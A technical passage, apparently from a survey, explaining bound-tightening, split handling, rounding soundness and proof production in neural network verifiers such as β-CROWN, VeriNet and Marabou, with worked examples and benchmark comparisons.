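Their idea is to subtract a multiple of the constraint from a lower bound. In the branch x3 ≥ 0, the product β·x3 is never negative for any β ≥ 0, so subtracting it from a valid lower expression leaves another valid lower expression. For x7 this gives

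x7 ≥ x3 − β·x3 = (1 − β)·(x1 + x2).

With β = 0, this is the ordinary CROWN bound and its minimum is −2. With β = 1, the input terms cancel and the minimum is 0. With β = 2, it is −2 again. Every allowed β gives a sound lower bound, and the verifier searches for the β that gives the largest.

For x8, the expression x3 − 0.5·x4 − 1 − β·x3 has a minimum of −3 at β = 0 and −2 for any β between 0.5 and 1.5. The multipliers have recovered both bounds without using the root's results, but they cannot improve the upper bound of 5.5 on x11, because the values x1 = x2 = 1 and x6 = 1 satisfy the split constraint and all the relaxations and give x11 = 5.5. Only a tighter relaxation of x6 or another split can rule out these values.

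In a full network, each split neuron has its own multiplier. During back-substitution, β-CROWN subtracts the multiplier from that neuron's coefficient if the split made the neuron active, and adds it if the split made the neuron inactive. For an upper bound, the signs are reversed. The rest of the pass is unchanged, so one evaluation has the same asymptotic complexity as CROWN. The verifier then improves the multipliers and the slopes of the lower lines together, using a few steps of gradient ascent.

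Wang and colleagues prove that the result for tuned slopes still holds when the split constraints are added to the linear program. With fixed concrete bounds for the hidden neurons, the best settings reach the program's optimum. Tuning those bounds too can again improve on that optimum. Giving every hidden neuron its own set of variables would create too many, so the neurons in each layer share one set.

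A verifier can also use the multipliers to detect contradictory splits. Suppose x1 is limited to [−1, −0.5] and the search has made both x3 and x4 active. Either neuron can be active on its own, since x3 and x4 both range over [−2, 0.5], but they cannot both be active because x3 + x4 = 2·x1 ≤ −1. Concrete bounds on single neurons might not show this. But subtracting β·x3 + β·x4 = 2β·x1 from any lower bound raises it by at least β. Since β can be arbitrarily large, the lower bound can grow without limit, which proves that the branch is empty.

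CROWN with splits alone can miss such contradictions even after splitting every ReLU, so it needs a linear programming solver to be complete, as Wang and colleagues point out. Marabou has such a solver, which receives x3 ≥ 0 as a bound on an ordinary variable and applies it together with all the other constraints. DeepPoly's omissions can therefore lengthen Marabou's search but cannot make its answers wrong.

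The difference can be large. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with Fast-and-Complete, a verifier that runs CROWN on a graphics processor without split constraints. On 100 properties of the deepest of three CIFAR-10 networks, Fast-and-Complete averaged 2,455 branches and 106 seconds, while β-CROWN averaged 205 branches and 6 seconds with BaBSR, a common rule for choosing splits. On the base network, Fast-and-Complete reached the one-hour limit on 17% of properties and β-CROWN on 6%. The verifiers differ in other ways, including how they tune the hidden neurons' bounds, so the multipliers may not account for the whole improvement.

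### Three meanings of "incremental"

After a split, a verifier can save work by keeping the inherited concrete bounds, recomputing only the layers after the split, or correcting the old symbolic expressions instead of building new ones. All three techniques are called "incremental", but a verifier may use one without the others.

Keeping inherited bounds adds the least overhead, since it only requires storing two numbers per neuron. It prevents the losses seen in the branch x3 ≥ 0 but doesn't speed up the next analysis.

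Recomputing only the layers that a split affects saves time. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (Henriksen, 2019) describes VeriNet, a verifier that builds on Neurify's forward symbolic intervals. A split leaves the expressions in earlier layers unchanged, so VeriNet keeps those and recomputes only the split neuron and the layers after it. When it backtracks, it starts recomputing from the earliest layer in which it has removed a split.

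The largest network in Henriksen's experiments had 55,616 ReLUs, and exploring the first branch usually took more than 60 seconds. At that rate, a process that recomputed everything could explore at most 60 branches before the one-hour limit. (Henriksen gives a maximum of 360, which would mean 10 seconds per branch.) With partial recomputation, each process explored nearly 6,000 branches. VeriNet benefits particularly on convolutional networks, where it tends to split in the later layers.

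VeriNet has to store the expressions for every layer, which takes a lot of memory. For this network, the first layer alone needs several hundred megabytes, and this limited how many processes could run in parallel. For each waiting branch, VeriNet therefore stores only the splits made so far and a matrix of the best concrete bounds for each neuron. A process that takes a branch from the shared queue has to recompute all the expressions, so processes mostly work on their own branches.

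Partial recomputation saves less work with back-substitution than with a forward symbolic pass. In a network with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, as in ACAS Xu, a full DeepPoly pass needs about 2.6 million multiplications. After a split in the third hidden layer, only the last three layers need new bounds, but the calculation for each still runs all the way back to the inputs. Those three layers take 2.3 million multiplications, so the saving is only 11%. After a split in the fifth layer, the saving is 61%. A forward symbolic pass saves 40% and 80% in the same two cases.

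Correcting the old expressions is faster still. At the root, the upper expression for x11 contained the term 1.5·x5, for which DeepPoly substituted 1.5·(0.5·x3 + 1). In the branch x3 ≥ 0, the exact substitute is 1.5·x3. The difference is 0.75·x3 − 1.5, and adding it to the root's final expression gives

(x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4) + 0.75·(x1 + x2) − 1.5 = 1.75·x1 + 1.25·x2 + 2.5,

the same expression as before. In the branch x3 ≤ 0, the substitute is 0, and the corrected expression is 0.25·x1 − 0.25·x2 + 2.5, which is at most 3.

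This shortcut gives the best available bounds here, but it generally gives looser ones because it keeps the old lines for all later ReLUs. In the branch x3 ≤ 0, for instance, it still uses the sloped upper line for x10, although the ReLU after x8 is now inactive. Such an approximation is more useful for comparing possible splits than for bounding the branch the verifier chooses.

Marabou keeps inherited bounds and runs the analysis again. Wu and colleagues say that the analysis starts from the latest variable bounds at each new search state, and their description of the Network-level Reasoner doesn't mention skipping layers or correcting expressions. Skipping layers would be less straightforward in Marabou than in VeriNet because Marabou's constraint-level rules can tighten the bounds of neurons in layers before the split, and the lines for those neurons could then be improved. Reusing the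 old lines would still be sound, but the analysis would miss some of the possible tightening.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* adds a technique to Marabou that records impossible combinations of phases and reuses them in later, related queries.

### The cost per search state

If Marabou runs a full DeepPoly pass at every search state, the total computation is that of one pass times the number of states. For the property about a distant, much slower intruder, Reluplex needed 1.5 million case splits across 41 networks, which create about 3 million branches. At 2.6 million multiplications per branch, DeepPoly would need about 8 trillion multiplications. A processor core that performed a billion per second would take a little over two hours, compared with the roughly 110 hours that Reluplex spent on the same networks in 2017. The passes would therefore be worth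 running on networks of this size even if the bounds eliminated only a few per cent of the branches.

The computation needed for a pass grows with the cube of the layer width and the square of the depth, so on larger networks a verifier has to close many more branches per pass to save time overall.

Updating the linear programs also takes time. Henriksen found that in some cases VeriNet spent close to 40% of its running time adding constraints to the linear programming solver and removing them, while solving the programs usually took less than 10%. VeriNet writes each split as a constraint on a symbolic expression, and it has to replace that constraint whenever an earlier split changes the expression. Marabou avoids this because its splits are bounds on variables already in the tableau.

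### Splitting the input region instead

A verifier can also split the problem into smaller ones by dividing the range of an input. Back-substitution fully accounts for such a split because its last step uses the input ranges directly, so no constraint is lost and no multipliers are needed. However, the split affects the network from the first layer onwards, so the verifier must recompute the bounds for every layer.

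If the verifier combines DeepPoly with interval bounds, bisecting x2 in the running example gives upper bounds for x11 of 3.89 where x2 ≤ 0 and 5.22 where x2 ≥ 0. The second bound is slightly too high, and bisecting that half again gives 4.32 and 5.08. This takes three boxes, the same as the number of leaves in the tree that split on x3 and x4. Bisecting x1 instead also works but takes four boxes. With ReluVal's constant bounds, bisecting x1 can never succeed.

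Input splits have a weakness of their own, which Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, demonstrate with a tiny network. It computes the maximum of two inputs x and y in [0, 1] as

max(0, x) + max(0, y − x),

and the property is that the output never exceeds 1. The second ReLU changes phase along the diagonal y = x. However often a verifier bisects x, the box next to x = 1 still contains points on both sides of the diagonal. After n bisections, the upper bound for that box is 1 + 1/(2^n + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. (A property with some slack, such as an output of at most 1.01, would be proved after seven bisections.)

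Their verifier, DCut, cuts the input region along the diagonal. It rotates the coordinates so that one new input is proportional to y − x, and the split becomes an ordinary bound on that input. In the part where y ≥ x, the rotated analysis still gives an upper bound of 1.5. But DCut also records that the second ReLU is now active and repeats the analysis in the original coordinates, where the output simplifies to x + (y − x) = y and cannot exceed 1. In the other part, the output is x. Two subproblems are enough, provided that DCut combines the results from both coordinate systems.

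Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on ACAS Xu. DCut analysed fewer subproblems in 93.53% of cases. On one instance, it closed 17,532 subproblems, compared with ReluVal's 621,592. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of cases, because it has to solve linear programs to find the new input ranges, which makes each subproblem take longer.

Marabou's parallel split-and-conquer mode, which can split on inputs, divides a query into subqueries and gives each a time limit. If a subquery times out, Marabou divides it further and gives the new subqueries more time. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) describes a version that starts with one subquery per processor, splits each one that times out into four, and multiplies the time limit by 1.5. By default, Marabou 2.0 splits the input ranges when the network has at most ten inputs, and splits on ReLUs or other piecewise-linear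 constraints when it has more.

The threshold fits Henriksen's observation that splits work best in small layers. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs but 50 neurons in each hidden layer, so halving one input range restricts a large part of the problem, whereas halving the range of one pixel in an image with hundreds of independent pixels changes very little. But even a large image has a one-dimensional input region if the property concerns a change in brightness, because all the pixels shift by the same amount. Neurify can then halve all their ranges at once.

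## Rounding errors, explanations and proofs

Overly loose bounds only slow Marabou down, but a bound that is too tight can make its answer wrong. Every search state below the error inherits the bad bound, so a single one can make Marabou miss a counterexample anywhere in that subtree.

### How a wrong bound produces a false UNSAT

For the query x11 ≥ 4.8, which is SAT, preprocessing gave x7 ≥ 1.8 and DeepPoly gave x7 ≤ 3. If a bug made DeepPoly return x7 ≤ 1.7 instead, the lower bound would exceed the upper bound, and Marabou would wrongly answer UNSAT without starting the search. A wrong upper bound of −0.1 on x8 would also lead to a wrong UNSAT, but less visibly, by fixing the ReLU after x8 as inactive. Then x10 would be 0 and x11 could be at most 3 + 0 + 1 = 4, below the required 4.8.

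Rounding errors are far smaller than this, so they matter only when a query leaves almost no slack. The query x11 ≥ 5 has exactly one solution, x1 = x2 = 1. Since x10 ≤ 2, the requirement implies x7 ≥ 2. Once the search has split on x3 and x4, DeepPoly's upper bound for x7 is also exactly 2. If rounding lowered it by one unit in the last digit in both leaves that contain the solution, Marabou would close them and return UNSAT. (Computers store these particular numbers exactly, but the weights of a trained network are rarely so convenient.)

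A user can check a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample. A bare UNSAT answer gives the user nothing to check.

### Rounding outwards

If a ReLU's pre-activation x lies in [−1, 0.5], DeepPoly's upper line is y ≤ (x + 1)/3. With 1/3 rounded to three decimal places, the line gives 0.1665 + 0.333 = 0.4995 at x = 0.5. The ReLU outputs 0.5 there, so the rounded line is no longer an upper bound. Double-precision numbers have about 16 significant digits, which makes the error much smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

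Singh and colleagues keep DeepPoly sound by storing each coefficient as a small interval that contains the exact value, here [0.333, 0.334]. In every operation, they round the lower end down and the upper end up. At x = 0.5, the line then gives at most 0.167 + 0.334 = 0.501, which is slightly too high but still a valid bound.

It is less clear whether Marabou's own version of DeepPoly rounds outwards. Even if it does, the simplex engine also uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can wrongly report that a branch has no solution. Marabou's developers have concentrated on checking UNSAT answers afterwards, using a proof that the verifier produces.

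Neither approach covers rounding in the deployed network. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) points out that verifiers currently assume an ideal mathematical implementation of the network, whereas the real one rounds too.

### The claim that ReluVal is unsound

In *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) call ReluVal's symbolic interval propagation unsound and refer to their Section 5 for the reason. There they criticize Reluplex, Planet and Sherlock for relying on floating-point linear programming solvers, which can declare a feasible system infeasible or the reverse. The section doesn't mention ReluVal, and the objection doesn't apply to its symbolic intervals, because ReluVal computes them without a linear programming solver.

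ReluVal's method is sound in exact arithmetic because both of the expressions it substitutes for an unfixed ReLU are valid bounds. Rounding in the code could still make it unsound, but Wang, Pei and colleagues had already addressed this in the ReluVal paper by describing how they round every newly calculated interval outwards. The implementation could contain mistakes, but Yang and colleagues don't identify any. They argue that their own method is sound because it substitutes linear expressions exactly, but this doesn't address rounding either.

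One result in their experiments may have come from a wrong bound. They ran Reluplex on 25 robustness queries, with and without bounds from their analysis, and the answers agreed on 24. On the other query, Reluplex alone returned SAT and Reluplex with the extra bounds returned UNSAT. The paper doesn't comment on the difference. If the two runs posed the same query, one answer must be wrong. Reluplex may have reported a false counterexample, as the developers of Sherlock had found it doing in other cases, or a bound may have excluded a real one. Running the network on the reported counterexample would have shown whether it was real.

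### Marabou's proofs of UNSAT

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* describes how Marabou can produce a proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. The proof is a tree with the same shape as the search. Each inner node records a case split, and each leaf contains evidence that its branch has no solution.

The evidence at a leaf relies on Farkas' lemma, which states that if a set of linear equations and variable bounds has no solution, then some weighted sum of the equations contradicts the bounds. The weights, one per equation, form a Farkas vector. The checker adds up the weighted equations and moves every term to the left, so the left side must equal 0. If the left side is negative for all values within the bounds, the branch is empty.

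The branch x3 ≤ 0 of the query x11 ≥ 5.2 gives a short example. Assume that Marabou has merged x9 with x7 and starts from the interval bounds x6 ≤ 2 and x10 ≤ 2. The split adds x5 ≤ 0. Adding the equations for x7 and x11 gives

x5 + x6 + x10 + 1 − x11 = 0.

Before checking this sum, Marabou may also tighten x10, because the split makes x8 ≤ 0 and therefore x10 ≤ 0. The left side of the sum is then at most 0 + 2 + 0 + 1 − 5.2 = −2.2, which closes the leaf. The Farkas vector has 1 for each of the two equations and 0 for the others.

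The step from x8 ≤ 0 to x10 ≤ 0 uses the ReLU rather than a linear equation, so the proof records it as a lemma. A lemma contains a Farkas vector for the old bound, the name of the ReLU rule, and the new bound. The checker rejects any rule not on its fixed list. After it accepts a lemma, later Farkas vectors can use the new bound like any other.

Marabou keeps one Farkas vector for each variable's current lower bound and one for its upper bound, because it may tighten bounds many thousands of times and storing a proof of each step would take too much memory. When it derives a bound from earlier ones, it combines their vectors with the weights it used to combine the bounds, and adds the equation it used. The new vector justifies the bound directly from the query, the splits and the lemmas, however many steps came between. With n variables and m equations, the vectors take memory proportional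 to n·m.

The whole proof can still be very large, because the tree can have exponentially many leaves. If a method always produced proofs of polynomial size, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The 2022 experiments used 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou found 113 UNSAT. The checker examined more than 1.46 million leaves and rejected 77, or about one in 19,000. It accepted every leaf for 97 of the 113 queries, and 55 of the rejections came from a single query. cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, then proved every rejected leaf UNSAT in under 20 seconds each. Rounding had probably made some of the proofs invalid, but it had not led to a wrong answer.

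These proofs start from the preprocessed query, so checking them would not reveal an error in preprocessing. Users also have to trust the checker, which avoids division to keep its arithmetic stable. A team that includes Isac and Katz, two of the proof method's developers, has built a formally verified checker in the theorem prover Imandra. Isac and colleagues want to extend that checker to bound-tightening lemmas.

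### Why a DeepPoly bound doesn't fit

DeepPoly's bound x7 ≤ 3 is correct, but no Farkas vector can derive it from the constraints in Marabou's tableau. For the ReLU from x3 to x5, these constraints are the auxiliary equation a = x5 − x3 and the individual bounds on x3, x5 and a. Setting x1 = x2 = 0, x5 = x6 = 2 and both auxiliary variables to 2 satisfies all the constraints and gives x7 = 4. DeepPoly excludes this point with the sloping upper lines for x5 and x6, which the tableau doesn't contain.

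With those lines included, the back-substitution becomes a weighted sum:

| Constraint | Weight |
|---|---|
| x7 = x5 + x6 | 1 |
| x5 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1 | 1 |
| x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1 | 1 |
| x3 = x1 + x2 | 0.5 |
| x4 = x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| x1 ≤ 1 | 1 |

Everything except x7 cancels, which leaves x7 ≤ 3. The weights are the coefficients from each of DeepPoly's replacement steps, which are also the multipliers that link DeepPoly to linear programming duality. To produce a certificate, Marabou would have to save these coefficients as well as the final bound.

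It would also have to prove each sloping line. The line for x5 is valid only if x3 lies in [−2, 2], so a lemma for it would need Farkas vectors for both bounds and a new rule for deriving the line from them. In later layers the proofs become nested. The bound x11 ≤ 5.5 also uses the line for x10, which depends on both bounds of x8, and these can also come from back-substitution. Isac and colleagues say that abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes DeepPoly, is harder to support than Marabou's existing rules because it requires proving linear relaxations.

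### What proof mode gives up

Marabou almost certainly runs without DeepPoly and symbolic intervals when it produces proofs. In the 2022 experiments, the researchers turned off every component that derived bounds but could not yet record how it derived them, except preprocessing. They listed abstract interpretation as future work and cited the DeepPoly paper as an example. Wu and colleagues say only that proof mode in version 2.0 supports a subset of Marabou's features, but Isac and colleagues still listed abstract interpretation as future work in late 2025.

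The effect of this restriction on performance is hard to quantify. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* reports that producing proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. The unsupported components were turned off during these experiments, so that figure includes the time spent on bookkeeping but not the effect of losing DeepPoly's bounds.

The loss can be considerable even on a tiny network. For the query x11 ≥ 4.8, DeepPoly's bound x7 ≤ 3 let the constraint-level rules fix two more ReLUs. With only x7 ≤ 4, those ReLUs stay unfixed, and Marabou may have to split on them. On a larger network, each extra split also makes the proof longer.

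Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that verifiers disable optimizations that lack proof support, and that this slows the verifiers down. To address this, the researchers prove the property for a smaller, abstract network. The complete proof shows that the property holds for the abstract network and that this network covers everything the original can do.

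CORA, a verification toolbox, builds the abstract network by removing neurons with similar bounds and adding their possible contribution to the next layer as an interval. In the running example, CORA could replace x6 with the interval [0, 2] in the sums for x7 and x8. Each sum could then take a different value from that interval, so x11 could reach 7, and the abstraction would be too coarse to prove x11 < 5.2. In such cases, the method finds a spurious counterexample, restores some of the detail and tries again.

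The algorithm doesn't certify DeepPoly's bounds, but it can use them in its first step, which verifies the abstract network without producing a proof. Any verifier can run this step with all its optimizations on. The algorithm then runs a proof-producing verifier on the same network only if the answer is UNSAT. Elboher and colleagues present this as work in progress and leave the evaluation for later, so it is an open question whether the smaller network saves enough time to offset the second run.

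### Which splits caused the conflict

When a modern SAT solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the decisions that caused it and stores a clause that forbids this combination in the rest of the search. This technique is called conflict-driven clause learning, and several neural network verifiers, including NeuralSAT, use it or something close to it. *DeepCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) manages the learned clauses asynchronously to reduce the overhead, and reports significant speed-ups in most cases on ACAS Xu and MNIST.

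A clause helps more when it names fewer decisions. Suppose Marabou is working on x11 ≥ 5.2 and first makes x4 active, then x3 inactive. Because of the first split, DeepPoly can replace x6 by x4 exactly. It derives x11 ≤ x4 + 1 ≤ 3, so Marabou closes the branch. The calculation used both splits, so the safe conclusion is that x4 cannot be active while x3 is inactive, which rules out only the branch Marabou has just closed.

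The only bound in the Farkas sum for x3 ≤ 0 that comes from a split is x5 ≤ 0, so x3 cannot be inactive, whatever the phase of x4. When the search reaches the branch x4 ≤ 0, the solver can immediately make x3 active instead of splitting on it.

DeepPoly's result does not show which case splits it depends on. Back-substitution starts from the latest concrete bounds of all earlier neurons, and any of these bounds may depend on any earlier split on the search path. Unless the verifier records where each bound came from, it has to include every split on the path in its explanation.

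*PICID* (2025) derives its clauses from proofs. When it closes a branch, it works backwards through the proof from the contradiction, following each lemma to the bounds it was derived from. When it reaches a bound introduced by a split, it adds the opposite phase to the clause. It saves the result for each lemma to avoid analysing it twice. Each learned clause also gets its own minimized proof.

### Removing what a proof doesn't need

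Shorter proofs help both checking and clause learning, because a proof that uses fewer bounds usually depends on fewer splits. Isac and colleagues shorten Marabou's proofs in two stages.

Marabou first traces which lemmas each leaf uses and which earlier lemmas those depend on. It deletes the unused lemmas once it has finished with the part of the tree where they apply. On ACAS Xu, this reduced the average proof from 302,021 vectors to 59,231. On five other benchmarks, the reduction ranged from 24% to 69%.

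The second stage uses the slack in each contradiction, which is how far the maximum of the sum lies below 0. In the branch x3 ≤ 0, that maximum was −2.2. Without the lemma x10 ≤ 0, the checker would use the original bound x10 ≤ 2, which raises the maximum by 2, to −0.2. This is still below 0, so the proof doesn't need the lemma. The algorithm tries the lemmas with the smallest effect first and removes as many as the slack allows. With this stage included, the average reduction was between 37% and 82%, depending on the benchmark.

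The reduction in memory use mattered most on ACAS Xu. With 16 GB, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of 180 queries and completed 82 UNSAT proofs. Tracing dependencies eliminated these failures and raised the number of completed proofs to 107, although 29 queries now reached the five-hour time limit. For the queries that all versions solved, verification took about 13% longer, but the average checking time fell from 66 seconds to 9.

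### Conflicts that outlast a query

In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Marabou records every split on the path when it closes a branch, instead of looking for the cause of the conflict. This is safe however the verifier obtained its bounds, so it works with DeepPoly. The recorded conflict is useless for the rest of the same search, but it can help a later query, which starts a new tree and may reach the same combination of phases.

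A conflict remains valid if the new query has the same network and its input and output regions lie within the old ones. For example, x3 cannot be inactive when x11 ≥ 5.2, and this still holds for x11 ≥ 5.3 or a smaller range of inputs. It does not hold for x11 ≥ 2.9, because x1 = 1 and x2 = −1 give x11 = 3 and x3 = 0, and the ReLU of x3 can then count as inactive.

In each search state, after the usual bound propagation, Marabou passes the phases fixed so far to a SAT solver that holds the inherited conflicts. If the solver finds that the combination is forbidden, Marabou closes the branch. The solver may also find that another ReLU has only one possible phase left, which Marabou then turns into new numeric bounds.

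Tests of this technique used tasks that produce many related queries. One task was to find the largest safe change to an MNIST image by binary search, where each query can inherit conflicts from all earlier queries with larger changes. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of images solved rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. The average time fell by a larger proportion, from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds over 491 queries, when Marabou repeatedly split the input region of queries about a spacecraft docking controller.

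Marabou recorded an average of 107 conflicts per image in the first task, but used them to close a branch or fix a phase only about eight times. Conflicts that include every split rarely match a later path. Shorter conflicts would match more often, but finding them would require additional analysis, which the researchers leave to future work.

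## Measured effect on Reluplex and Marabou

Running the same verifier on the same queries with and without neuron bounds is the most direct way to measure their contribution. Yang and colleagues did this with Reluplex, which on its own derives bounds from one constraint at a time. Most comparisons involving Marabou are between whole tools or versions, so the effect of the bounds is harder to isolate.

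### Reluplex with and without symbolic bounds

Yang and colleagues used forward symbolic propagation that treats fixed ReLUs as ReluVal does. For an unfixed ReLU, it introduces a new variable that ranges from 0 to the ReLU's upper bound.

Unlike ReluVal's constants, such a variable can cancel later. In the running example, x10 would cancel from the difference x11 − x12, as it does in DeepPoly. But x5 and x6 would become two unrelated variables in [0, 2], which loses the fact that they can't both be 2. The upper bound of x11 would still be 7, as with interval arithmetic. The experiment therefore tests bounds that are often weaker than DeepPoly's.

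Yang and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five input points, with five sizes of input change between 0.01 and 0.1. Each of the 25 queries checked whether a change of that size could alter the network's advice. Computing the bounds once, before the search, took less than a second per query. The total running time fell from 9.2 hours to 1.4 hours, a speed-up of 6.5 times.

Grouping the queries by answer shows where the time went.

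| Answer | Queries | Reluplex alone | Reluplex with the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSAT in both runs | 19 | 31,571 s | 4,529 s |
| SAT in both runs | 5 | 184 s | 105 s |
| SAT alone, UNSAT with the bounds | 1 | 1,236 s | 442 s |

All 19 UNSAT queries became faster. One fell from 6,513 seconds to 141, and another only from 49 to 40. Six have a recorded time of 0 seconds with the bounds, which suggests that almost nothing was left to search. Two SAT queries became slightly slower. This makes sense because Reluplex must close every branch to prove a query UNSAT, but needs only one counterexample to show that it is SAT and may find one early without the bounds.

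The total depends heavily on a few hard queries. One of them, whose solving time fell from 14,301 seconds to 2,002, accounts for 44% of the time saved. The query with conflicting answers affects the total much less, and leaving it out would raise the speed-up to 6.9 times. The published version of the paper, unlike the earlier one, mentions this conflict and suggests a floating-point error as the cause. It also gives a one-hour time limit for fully connected networks, but that limit can't have applied here because three of the Reluplex runs took longer.

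Only the initial bounds changed between the two runs, so this experiment isolates their effect well. It doesn't show how much the symbolic expressions themselves contributed, because no third run started from plain interval bounds. It also doesn't measure the effect of recomputing the bounds after each split.

### How many neurons the bounds fixed

Yang and colleagues also counted the ReLUs that their bounds fixed, but on MNIST classifiers instead of the ACAS Xu network. In these tests, any pixel with a brightness of at least 1 − δ could become brighter, up to the maximum of 1. A larger δ lets more pixels change, and by larger amounts. The table gives the number of fixed ReLUs for one image, first with interval arithmetic and then with symbolic propagation.

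| Hidden ReLUs | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 103 → 118 | 59 → 113 | 38 → 107 |
| 600 | 289 → 589 | 160 → 510 | 106 → 236 |
| 1,200 | 472 → 1,176 | 247 → 790 | 181 → 250 |
| 1,800 | 469 → 1,773 | 271 → 741 | 177 → 263 |

At δ = 0.1, symbolic propagation left only 27 of the largest network's 1,800 ReLUs unfixed, while interval arithmetic left 1,331. At δ = 0.6, symbolic propagation left 1,537 unfixed and had lost most of its advantage. When many ReLUs in the early layers are unfixed, the later expressions consist mainly of new variables with no known connection to one another, so symbolic propagation can only add up their ranges, as interval arithmetic does.

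Better bounds were still possible in those cases. Planet, another SMT-based verifier, approximates unfixed ReLUs with linear constraints. On the network with 600 ReLUs, it fixed 493 of them at δ = 0.6, more than twice as many as symbolic propagation. But Planet took much longer on the larger networks and reached the one-hour limit on the one with 1,800 ReLUs.

The widths of the output ranges follow the same trend. Yang and colleagues averaged them over 1,000 images on a network with 60 ReLUs. At δ = 0.1, symbolic propagation gave output ranges 6% as wide as those from interval arithmetic, and this rose to 20% at δ = 0.6.

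### Marabou against ReluVal

In 2019, Marabou's developers compared its first version with ReluVal on 180 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of one hour per query. With four cores, Marabou did better on some queries but generally did not outperform ReluVal. With 64 cores, Marabou was faster on average, and both tools solved every query within two hours, except for a few on which ReluVal crashed.

The developers concluded from the four-core result that Marabou needed more network-level reasoning. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because Marabou already computed symbolic bounds like ReluVal's and the two tools differed in many other ways. ReluVal bisects the input region and never solves a linear program, whereas Marabou also ran simplex steps, repaired ReLUs and split on their phases. Marabou may have been slower because it ran its symbolic analysis less often, or because simplex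 took up most of the time. The 64-core result also depends on how well each tool divides its work.

### Marabou 2.0 against an early version

Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications. The queries concerned loops in robot navigation, image classification under changes such as haze, patterns of active neurons, and explanations of a classifier's decisions. Each run had one core, 8 GB of memory and one hour of processor time. Version 2.0 ran without Gurobi.

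Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast as the early version on 428 queries (57%) and at least ten times as fast on 263 (35%). Its median peak memory use was 57 MB, down from 604 MB.

The early version used symbolic bound propagation and version 2.0 uses DeepPoly by default, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that change from the effects of others. DeepSoI also replaced the old repair procedure, case splits stopped adding equations to the tableau, and bound propagation in preprocessing became about 60 times faster. Wu and colleagues say that bound propagation in preprocessing could be a bottleneck in the first version, so speeding it up might alone explain a large speed-up on some queries.

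Marabou 2.0 still includes symbolic bound propagation, so running the same queries with each analysis, symbolic bound propagation and DeepPoly, would isolate the effect of the bounds.

### Competition results

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, compares complete tools on shared benchmarks. Marabou came second in 2023, with the highest score of any verifier that ran without a graphics processor, according to Wu and colleagues. In 2024 it came third of eight, behind α,β-CROWN and PyRAT (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). PyRAT also ran without a graphics processor, so Marabou no longer had the highest score in that group. The competition ran again in 2025, so these rankings may be out of date.

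The 2024 scoring gave a tool 10 points for each correct answer within the time limit and deducted 150 for each wrong one, with no bonus for speed. The organizers then rescaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100. The Marabou team listed 11 of the 20 benchmarks as ones it took part in, while α,β-CROWN took part in all 20. A tool's ranking therefore depends on the range of networks it supports as well as on its bounds and search.

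α,β-CROWN, Marabou and fourth-placed nnenum all use some form of back-substitution, so that alone doesn't determine the ranking. α,β-CROWN also tunes its slopes, includes split constraints in the bounds and runs on a GPU.

The competition also exposed wrong UNSAT answers from Marabou on vision transformers. These image classifiers multiply neurons together and contain softmax layers, which turn scores into probabilities. For these networks, Marabou ran a DeepPoly-style analysis and then passed the whole problem to Gurobi, which could report that there was no solution where counterexamples were expected. The α,β-CROWN team found the problem, and Brix and colleagues report that Marabou's developers were still investigating it. An invalid bound, an encoding error or a numerical error in Gurobi could each cause such an answer.

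### Bounding two or three neurons together

Shmuel and Katz designed a more controlled experiment on Marabou. They replaced the first run of DeepPoly, before any case split, with a tighter analysis, but still used DeepPoly to compute the bounds at every later search state. The difference between the two versions therefore comes from the initial bounds and the time needed to compute them.

Their analysis adds constraints that involve several neurons at once. The running example shows why this can help. DeepPoly bounds x5 and x6 separately, so at x1 = x2 = 1 it allows x5 = 2 and x6 = 1, and its upper bound for their sum is 3. Checking the two ReLUs together gives a tighter bound:

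- If both are active, x5 + x6 = x3 + x4 = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
- If only one is active, the sum equals x3 or x4, which is also at most 2.
- If both are inactive, the sum is 0.

So x5 + x6 ≤ 2 for every input. This lowers the upper bound of x7 to 2, and interval arithmetic then gives x11 ≤ 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. This bound proves the query x11 ≥ 5.2 UNSAT without splitting, which DeepPoly could not do.

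Generating such constraints for all neurons takes too long on larger networks. Shmuel and Katz therefore choose only two or three neurons at a time, and call the method partial multi-neuron relaxation (PMNR). Each round has five steps.

1. DeepPoly computes bounds for the whole network. If they contradict the query, the answer is UNSAT and the method stops.
2. The method gives each unfixed neuron a score. It bounds the output with the neuron in each of its phases, combines the results and measures how wide the output range still is. It then picks the layer with the highest total score, and the two or three highest-scoring neurons in that layer.
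3. It builds joint constraints from these neurons by adding or subtracting their post-activations, each measured from its own upper or lower line.
4. For each constraint, it computes a valid constant under every combination of the neurons' phases and keeps the weakest. Every input belongs to one of these combinations, so the constraint holds for all of them.
5. Gurobi solves linear programs forwards and backwards through the network, using the new constraints to tighten the bounds of individual neurons.

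The method repeats these steps for up to ten rounds, or until the bounds stop improving.

Step 2 adapts a rule that other verifiers use to decide where to split. A neuron is worth splitting on when its relaxation loses a lot of precision, so it is also a good candidate for a joint constraint.

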